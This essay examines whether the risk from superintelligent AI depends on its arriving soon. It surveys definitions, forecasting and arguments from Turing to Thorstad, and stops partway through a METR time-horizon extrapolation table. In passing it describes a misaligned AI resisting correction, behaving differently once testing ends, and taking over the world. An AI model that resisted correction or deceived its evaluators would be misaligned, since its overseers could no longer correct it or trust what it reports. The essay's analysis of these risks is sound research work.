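# Does the risk from superintelligent AI depend on its arriving soon?

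## What would it mean for the risk to depend on timing?

Some AI researchers and philosophers warn that an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person could cause human extinction. Critics often reply that this warning assumes such a system will arrive soon, but many who give the warning deny assuming this.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that he often meets people who believe with "an evangelical conviction" that godlike AI is about to arrive. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known people to warn of the risk, says the case "isn't about imminence" (Garrison Lovely, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete, late 2025). In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war and gives no date (reproduced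 in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*).

Some people who worry about superintelligent AI also expect it soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI that a company would prefer to all its human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. When someone believes both that superintelligent AI is dangerous and that it is near, it takes some care to tell which belief their worry depends on.

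### The terms

Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, so two people can agree on every fact about AI progress and still give very different dates for its arrival. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses tests designed for people to score systems from 0% to 100%. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, requires a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". That is a higher bar, since no single well-educated adult can do everything that humans collectively can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares these definitions and rejects both, arguing that human cognition is not very general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*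 (2026) adds that the well-educated-adult definition doesn't settle whether a system counts if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". A petition to halt its development, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, uses much the same definition. Two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, use the word more loosely in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applying it to any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes human-level AI. The period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it is called takeoff, and it could last weeks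 or decades.

A third term, transformative AI, means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, prefers this threshold because most plans for dealing with AI need to produce results before the world reaches it. Ord concedes that all these terms are vague, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the hours they will spend inside the cloud, even though they may argue about where it began once they are in it.

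A timeline is one person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Irreversible means impossible to undo no matter how much effort is made, so nobody gets to learn from a first failure. Lead time is the number of years needed to prepare for a danger, counted from the start of serious work.

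*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out, and then criticises, the usual argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are economically valuable and because training may produce them even when no one intends it. The goals they learn may differ from the ones people wanted to give them. A capable system with the wrong goals then has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected system would stop pursuing them. If the system can outthink its owners, they might not get a chance to fix the first serious mistake. Every step of this argument has its critics, but the steps concern what such a system would be like, so someone can accept or reject them without having any opinion about when it will arrive.

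### Four questions in one phrase

The claim that the risk "depends on timing" can mean that timing affects any of four things: whether there is a danger at all, how probable a catastrophe is, how much a later catastrophe matters, or whether anyone should act now.

Suppose engineers inspect a dam above a town and find that water is eroding its foundation. The dam will fail if nobody repairs it, but the engineers cannot tell in which year. The town is in danger whether that year is 2030 or 2090.

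The probability of a flood depends on the year the dam would fail, but only relative to other dates. The town floods if the dam fails before somebody repairs it. If the water company drains the reservoir in 2060 as planned, a dam that would have lasted until 2090 won't flood the town.

Then there is the question of how much a late flood matters. Many of the people it would kill in 2090 are not yet born. Whether their deaths should weigh less with the town council than deaths next spring is a question about values, and no inspection of the foundations will settle it. (Economists often express an answer as a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future harm counts for less than a present one.)

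What the town should do this year depends on how long the repair takes and how much warning the wall gives, even if the dam and its unknown year of failure stay the same. If the repair takes a weekend and the wall always leaks visibly for a month before it gives way, the council can post a watchman and do nothing more for now. If the repair takes eight years and the wall gives no sign, the council has to start work without knowing when the wall will fail.

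Arguments about AI often confuse the question of when superintelligence will arrive with the question of whether it is dangerous. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when they expected it. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni regarded as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published this result about timing as evidence that few experts think AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell himself had given that answer. An earlier survey, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had asked the most cited researchers in the field directly about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. More than half also thought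 it would be over 25 years before the chance of its having arrived reached 50%. Evidently a good many researchers thought AI could be dangerous even if it arrived late.

The same slide from doubting the timing to dismissing the risk happened in Washington in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many of its users. Obsolete reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", and that David Sacks, the administration's lead on AI policy, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Even if Krishnan was right about the date, Sacks's broader conclusion follows only if the case for danger depended on that date, which is the point in dispute.

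Other critics doubt that the danger exists or is likely, so it does not answer them to say that the risk doesn't depend on imminence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that no one has ever observed the things the argument for the danger requires, above all an AI that keeps improving itself without human direction. This objection would have force even if everyone agreed that superintelligence was a century away. Later evidence has weakened it somewhat. A year after El Louadi wrote, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though humans still direct that work and it is some way short of a machine redesigning itself alone. El Louadi's own conclusion, however, is scepticism about *near-term* catastrophe,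 together with advice that governments should turn to job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. Even if catastrophe is not near, it doesn't follow that governments should wait to address it without a further premise, which El Louadi gives as the claim that nobody can design controls for a system that does not yet exist.

Some arguments against prioritizing the risk now do not depend on when superintelligence will arrive. One participant in an online discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety* puts the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1%, but says that even at 1%, research on the problem would be a poor use of effort, because plenty of people already work on it and they have nothing real to study. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence might emerge, and proposes checkpoints on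 the path to extinction that would show when the risk had become pressing enough to put first. This is a good policy if warning signs appear before the disaster. By contrast, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it.

### How to read a timeline

Much of the remaining confusion comes from reducing a probability distribution over arrival dates to a single year. Here is an invented forecast, dated the end of 2026, of when human-level AI will arrive.

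| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 10% | 10% |
| 2037–2046 | 25% | 35% |
| 2047–2056 | 20% | 55% |
| 2057–2066 | 13% | 68% |
| 2067–2076 | 9% | 77% |
| 2077–2086 | 7% | 84% |
| 2087–2096 | 6% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | – |

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The running total passes 50% about three quarters of the way through the 2047–2056 row, so the median falls in 2054. The mode is the single most likely period, which in this table is 2037–2046 (in year-by-year forecasts, it is called the modal year). The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long right-hand side: AI can arrive a century later than expected but at most a few decades earlier. For the same reason, the mode is a poor guide to when human-level AI will have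 arrived, since the chance that it exists by the end of the most likely decade is only 35%.

The 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability. For this forecaster, it spans sixty years, from the end of 2036 to the end of 2096. The 10% before it, shown in the top row, is part of the early tail, which is the part of a timeline that covers arrival much sooner than the median.

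Mixing up these numbers can make a forecast seem to have changed more than it did. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, after the year they then thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts around the turn of the year, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* set out to correct this mistake in January 2026. Similarly, a reader who saw the imaginary forecaster's "most likely around 2042" in one article and "2054" in the next would conclude that the forecast had slipped by twelve years, though no figure had changed. Ord lists this habit of quoting a number without its error bars among the common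 errors he discusses in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026.

In the top row of the table, human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, so it is possible but not probable this decade. The forecaster would bet nine to one against it, and would also say that a 10% chance is large when the stakes are high enough. Ord thinks a substantial part of the public disagreement about timelines is between compatible claims like these. People who worry about AI say that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative voices say that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few, and both are right on Ord's own distribution.

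People also disagree about whether the top row should read 10% or something like 0.01%, and not knowing when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle that either way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it by present methods, write in "When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off. They are right, but not knowing the date isn't enough to justify 10% either, and that figure needs a separate argument.

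The median is enough for someone placing a bet at even odds, but someone who has to prepare for human-level AI needs to know the chance that it arrives before the preparations are finished. If making it safe takes fifteen years and serious work begins at the start of 2027, the work will finish at the end of 2041, halfway through the second row. If the 25% in that row is spread evenly, the chance that AI arrives before then is 10% plus half of 25%, or 22.5%. Someone who looked only at the median would expect the work to be finished twelve years before AI arrives.

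## What is the argument that dangerous AI need not be imminent?

The argument is about as old as the computer. Stories about creations that turn on their makers are older still, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, counts *Frankenstein* among the forerunners of the modern worry. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) gave a reason to think that somebody could build a thinking machine. A digital computer with the right program and enough storage can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is, broadly, a calculating machine, a computer can imitate it too. Nobody knew how to write the program, but Turing expected that somebody eventually would. He guessed that by the end of the century a machine's answers to typed questions would be very hard to tell from a person's.

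Turing was much less definite about the danger. He said a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Pigs or rats might in principle overtake humanity too, but nobody worries about that because it would take several million years. If machines ever did overtake people, he thought it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years, which made the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". A thousand years is nearly useless as a forecast, but Turing only needed a figure smaller than several million years to explain why people should worry about machines and not about pigs or rats.

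Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave no date for the danger he described in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It doesn't require machines to be more intelligent than people, only so fast that people don't understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles could win by the games' scoring rules while its country is destroyed. Wiener warned that when people cannot interrupt a machine's action in time or undo it, they need to be certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

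Some of Wiener's friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener would not endorse even that prediction. He did say that people's understanding of the machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance, and that science is slow work, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. Together, these two points give a reason to start early that doesn't depend on predicting when the machines will come.

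In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

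Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. But his explosion argument is about what would follow if someone built the machine, so his mistake about the date doesn't affect it. He also didn't think nearness was the problem; he opens the paper by declaring that the survival of humanity depends on building the machine *early*.

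Most of the founders of AI research expected human-level machines soon, often within about twenty years. Yet, as Nick Bostrom (2014) recounts in *Superintelligence*, they gave almost no thought to whether such machines could be dangerous, or to what would happen when machines surpassed human level. Wiener, by contrast, saw a danger but did not predict when it would arrive.

### Centuries will do

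In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument and set the clock deliberately slow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

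1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

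Chalmers lists several predictions with much earlier dates, including Good's deadline of 2000, which had already passed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky had since disowned. Chalmers himself would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though forecasters in late 2026 expect it sooner. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His argument doesn't depend on any of these dates, because it assumes only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries.

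Chalmers's phrase "within centuries" sets only a latest date for superintelligence, and so includes the possibility that it arrives next year. Prinz (2013), in a commentary on Chalmers, took the phrase to mean that superintelligence is not coming in our lifetimes. But on Chalmers's own odds, a child born in 2010 had a reasonable chance of living to see at least human-level AI. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the claim was too easy to reach. He agreed that civilisation should expect vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but thought anyone could get this result by extrapolating historical trends, with no need for an intelligence explosion.

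In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict its date with precision. He thought a breakthrough some time this century "somewhat likely". Gregor Betz mapped the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). The map's central thesis, which includes no date, is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

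Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the date. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing on which move. The beginner's certainty, though, comes from a long record of beginners losing to grandmasters, and there is no such record for superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares instead base their confidence on an account of what AI training produces, which other researchers dispute. Still, the chess example shows that someone can be confident about an outcome without knowing when it will happen.

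### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for preparing now in quite this form, but their contributions fit together like this:

1. People can build superintelligence, and some day they probably will.
2. If they build it without much better methods of control than they have today, it could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
3. Those methods will take a long time to develop, or at any rate nobody knows that they will be quick.
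4. There is a chance, too large to ignore, that superintelligence will arrive within a period that work done now could affect.
5. So there is a reason to start preparing now.

A real danger, however large, does not necessarily give the people who know of it a reason to act. Premises 1 and 2 contain no date, so if they are true today, they were also true in the year 1200. Someone who believed them then would have had no reason to act, because nothing that person could write or build would have made a machine safer eight centuries later.

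Premises 3 and 4 separate the present from the year 1200, and both are about time. People who say "it isn't about imminence" still need premise 4, but it is a weak claim. It doesn't say that superintelligence is near, or even that it will more likely than not come this century. People often weaken it further by saying that nobody can rule out an early arrival. That version is too weak to support the conclusion, because nobody can rule out many things that would be silly to spend money on. The chance has to be large enough to justify preparing, and how large that is depends on how much preparing costs and how bad the catastrophe would be.

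As with the dam, the longer the work takes, the more distant the arrival can be and still give people a reason to begin now. So someone who decides that the work is harder than they had thought can come to see preparation as urgent without expecting superintelligent AI any sooner.

### Objections that don't depend on the date

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. An article in Skeptic argues that the brain is a product of evolution, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a process with no foresight had produced the most intelligent arrangement of matter possible.

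Some experts reject premise 1. In 2016, Etzioni surveyed the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. A quarter of them said that superintelligence would never come, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, and nobody expected it sooner. Etzioni reported that 92.5% of respondents put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, but that figure combines people who said "never", and so reject premise 1, with people who accept it but expect to wait more than 25 years. Dafoe and Russell replied that people who expect a long wait may still be worried, but this doesn't address the quarter who said "never". Still, three quarters of the respondents accepted premise 1.

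The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an ambitious claim needs very good evidence, and that the available evidence points against it.

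One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. An AI doing research would face the same problem. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chips face physical limits as well, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Finally, in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance.

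Thorstad also takes apart the model of explosive growth in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposes that the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves is the effort that goes into improving it, divided by what he calls recalcitrance, which is the amount of effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Once the system does most of the work on itself, effort rises in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then

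d*I*/d*t* = *cI*,

which is ordinary exponential growth and may be quite slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent, so that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*², with the solution *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *cI*₀*t*),

and intelligence becomes infinite at the finite time *t* = 1/(*cI*₀). (No real system would get there, of course, but the formula describes growth that keeps speeding up until something stops it.) On Bostrom's figures, as Thorstad reports them, the infinity comes after 18 months.

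This argument depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falling over time. Bostrom's evidence is that the capacity of computers has doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would require each doubling to get easier relative to its size. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that a chip with millions of times more transistors is not millions of times more intelligent.

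That seems a good criticism of Bostrom's historical evidence. It weakens premise 1 much less, because that premise is about what will happen "some day" and doesn't mention an explosion. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and offers this as an example of growth that is often too slow to count as an explosion. It is fast enough for premise 1, and so is growth of 2% a year, which would produce the same increase in about 350 years. Thorstad also doubts that intelligence would keep up such steady growth. But a superintelligence in the sense used here only has to outperform the best people by a wide margin, and Thorstad concedes that the growing difficulty of research may not seriously threaten progress a modest distance beyond what people know now.

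The evidence from chess is also less damaging than it looks. Players' Elo ratings are on a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. So a steady, linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. (This does nothing for weather forecasts or oil reservoirs.)

More recent evidence suggests that the feedback Good described has started in some form. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate that AI was already responsible for much of a doubling in the pace of progress at one company. Thorstad never denied that AI could speed up AI research, and his reply to an earlier argument by Chalmers applies to this evidence too. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing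 of importance. Thorstad replied that this is one point on a curve, from very early on, when easy discoveries remained. A burst of acceleration in 2026 is also one point on a curve, and it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

If Thorstad is right, superintelligence would probably come gradually, and people would have more time to notice that something was going wrong. The objection is therefore more of a problem for premise 2, which requires a catastrophe that people can't reverse.

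Another critic of premise 2, Magnus Vinding (2018), complains in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that people use "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability, the sort of thing an IQ test measures, and then slip into using it to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. If superintelligence means being superb at achieving any goal, then a superintelligence could get its way by definition. If it means being superb at thinking, this needs an argument, because achieving a goal also takes things like money and a way to contact people, and a brilliant person without them poses little threat.

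Vinding is right that "cognitive ability" and "the ability to achieve goals" mean different things, so the argument also depends on what people will connect the system to. Companies have commercial reasons to give a capable system money, tools and access to their networks, which would bring its cognitive ability much closer to an ability to achieve goals. A machine can also do harm with hardly any cognitive ability, like the one that bankrupts Wiener's factory owner.

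Hanson raises a different doubt. He thinks the conflicts Chalmers describes, between beings with more mental capacity and beings with less, are common between generations. Older people lose control of the world to younger ones, and they don't usually call it a catastrophe. How well this comparison works depends on how fast the change happens. *When Is "Soon"?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, contrasts Chalmers's "within centuries" with the scenario Yudkowsky used to defend in debates there. In that scenario, an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world, and its values drift radically as it grows. That is very different from the handover between parents and children, but a change spread over two hundred years, in which each generation of machines took most of its values from the one before, might be more like it.

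So the length of the takeoff matters a great deal to premise 2, but its date does not. A takeover over one weekend in 2150 would be just as irreversible as one next weekend. Nor would a slow takeoff make premise 2 false. It would let engineers test their control methods on systems too weak to do serious harm, but they would eventually have to rely on those methods with a system strong enough that a failure would be final. Researchers disagree about how likely the methods are to keep working on the stronger system. Many machines work in use as they did in tests, but an AI system, unlike most machines, might have a reason to behave differently once the test is over.

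### The weak claim about time

Premise 3, that preparation may take a long time, assumes that people can prepare for a machine they have never seen. *Superintelligence* begins with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help them, and who disagree over whether to learn how to tame owls before looking for an egg. In the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* that Katja Grace led in 2014, one member sided with the sparrows who wanted the egg first, because studying owl control without an owl would be like studying zoology without animals. The member thought it would be better to raise a young owl, experiment on it, kill it before it got too large, and repeat.

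Another member replied with examples of useful work done in advance. Physicists research quantum computing without having quantum computers. Turing learned a lot about computers before there were any. NASA analyses a Mars rover at length before launch, although it can't test the rover on Mars. These examples show that early work is sometimes possible, but they all relied on well-understood theory. NASA's engineers know the gravity on Mars to several decimal places, and nobody has anything comparable for a superintelligence. The first member's objection has lost force since 2014 because researchers now have quite capable AI systems to experiment on.

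*The basic argument for AI safety*, the short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the probability that premise 4 needs. It argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk, and people ought not to neglect such risks. This is a much stronger claim about time than "within centuries", although 1% is far from a prediction that superintelligence is coming soon. This form of the argument doesn't need premise 3, because if the danger may be only a few years away, there is reason to start at once even on preparations that turn out to be quick.

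The participant who thought that the chance in any one decade was far below 1% supported this with the example of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. Ada Lovelace warned readers in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of its powers. Progress must have felt very fast, yet about a century passed before anyone completed a general-purpose electronic computer. A defender of the post answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of a long delay and still have left 1% for rapid progress. Another participant supposed that the chance of human-level AI in the next hundred years is only 25%. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, and even if the coming decade gets only a fifth of its share, the chance is still 0.5%.

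The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.5% depends entirely on the 25%, and someone who thinks today's methods won't lead to superintelligence won't accept the 25%. Still, a person who rejects premise 4 must be very sure either that superintelligence won't come this century or that, if it does, it will come late in the century. Few people who say it is "decades away" claim anything that strong.

### The asteroid and the aliens

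Defenders of the argument often use an analogy. Stuart Russell asks what people would do if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2067. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. This is a good answer to anyone who believes that a danger can be ignored now just because it is decades away. Waiting would be foolish in Russell's example because deflecting an asteroid takes years, so the example illustrates premise 3.

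But the astronomers in Russell's version know the asteroid's path and the year of impact, and they are certain or nearly certain that it will hit. If deflection takes fifteen years, they can begin in 2045 with time to spare. People who worry about AI have no known date to plan around, which on the whole is a reason to start earlier than the astronomers would. They are also much less sure that anything is going to hit. A closer comparison would be an object on a poorly known orbit, with perhaps a few per cent chance of striking at some unknown time this century. Many people would still want to prepare for that, but it is less obvious how much they should spend, and Russell's version is persuasive because the right response is obvious. People who fear superintelligence also have an option the astronomers lack, which is to persuade everybody not to build it.

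The other well-known analogy addresses the uncertainty about when superintelligent AI will arrive. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* quotes Stephen Hawking, who in 2014 imagined a superior alien civilisation sending humanity a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would not just tell the aliens to call when they got here. (*Mocking AI Panic* names Russell among Hawking's co-authors that year too, with the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark.) Doing nothing would be reckless even though nobody knew the year of arrival or what the aliens wanted. So even if we know neither when superintelligent AI will arrive nor what its goals will be, we have no good excuse for ignoring the problem. Literary Hub uses the quotation effectively against people who know a lot about AI and who move from "not soon" to "not ever" without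 noticing.

The comparison with an alien message can't persuade people who doubt that superintelligent AI is coming. A message from space would be excellent evidence that the aliens exist and are on their way. There is no such evidence for superintelligence, and the quarter of Etzioni's fellows who answered "never" were disputing that it will arrive at all. The comparison also leaves it unclear what humanity should do with its few decades. Nobody could say which defences would work against a civilisation known only to be superior, and a sceptic could fairly say the same about research on controlling a superintelligence. The real situation is better in this respect, because the people who build a superintelligence will have some influence over its goals, whereas the aliens' intentions would have been settled long before they sent the message.

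## How well can anyone predict when human-level AI will arrive?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Few people at the time knew more about AI, but both predictions were wrong by decades.

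Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later checked whether such mistakes were typical. In a study first published in 2012, they compared 95 predictions by experts and laypeople of when human-level AI would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, reports that nothing distinguished the experts' predictions from the laypeople's, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they made the forecast, although 95 predictions is a small sample.

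If those forecasters had been following real progress, the wait they predicted should have got shorter over time. Twenty years is also a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to interest a funder but far enough away that the forecaster may well have retired before anyone can check it.

Forecasts since 2020 have followed a different pattern. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The date moved 37 years earlier, whereas it would have moved six years later if forecasters had kept predicting AGI the same number of years away. Recent forecasters may be wrong too, but they are not making the mistake that Armstrong and Sotala found.

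### Asking experts and crowds

Katja Grace and colleagues run the largest surveys of AI researchers, writing to people who have published at the leading conferences. They received 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined forecast was an even chance of this happening by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047.

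Respondents to the same surveys also predicted when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers were 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 answer is 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for machines that can do every task, a gap that is hard to explain except by the wording. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents were told in both cases to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Perhaps people think of something like an exam question when they read "task" and of a surgeon when they read "occupation". A journalist could report either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey as the year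 AI researchers expect. Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The 2023 answers are also getting old. They appeared in a journal only in October 2025, and when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, no one had published a newer survey on that scale.

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their numbers whenever a new model comes out. The site scores them for accuracy, and their collective probabilities have been reliable on questions that have since been settled. But it can only score questions that can be settled, so it has to replace "human-level AI" with a list of things an AI must demonstrably do. The list is usually easier to satisfy than the idea it replaces, which makes the predicted dates earlier. Markets where people bet real money also have trouble with distant events, because few traders want to tie up their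 money for decades. With so few traders, a rich person with a stake in AI can move the price. And a good record on questions about the next few months doesn't show that the same people can date an event that has never happened before.

### Extending the curves

Other forecasters start from measurements of AI itself. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does and when developers could use a comparable amount for AI. Cotra's median was about 2050. Since then, computing power and the efficiency of AI software have both grown faster than Cotra assumed, and analysts who put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in such assumptions can move the date by decades. Also, nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation would produce human-level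 AI.

The most influential curve now comes from METR, the AI evaluator. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system and records how often it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

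P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and β is how steeply success falls as *t* rises. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the horizon.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with more tasks and found that recent growth was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, put the new rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

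It is easy to extend this curve, and the result depends on two choices. One is whether the recent doubling time or the older, slower one will hold. The other is how long a horizon an AI needs before it counts as human-level. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the arithmetic gives these dates:

| Horizon needed, in working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
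| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | June 2032 |

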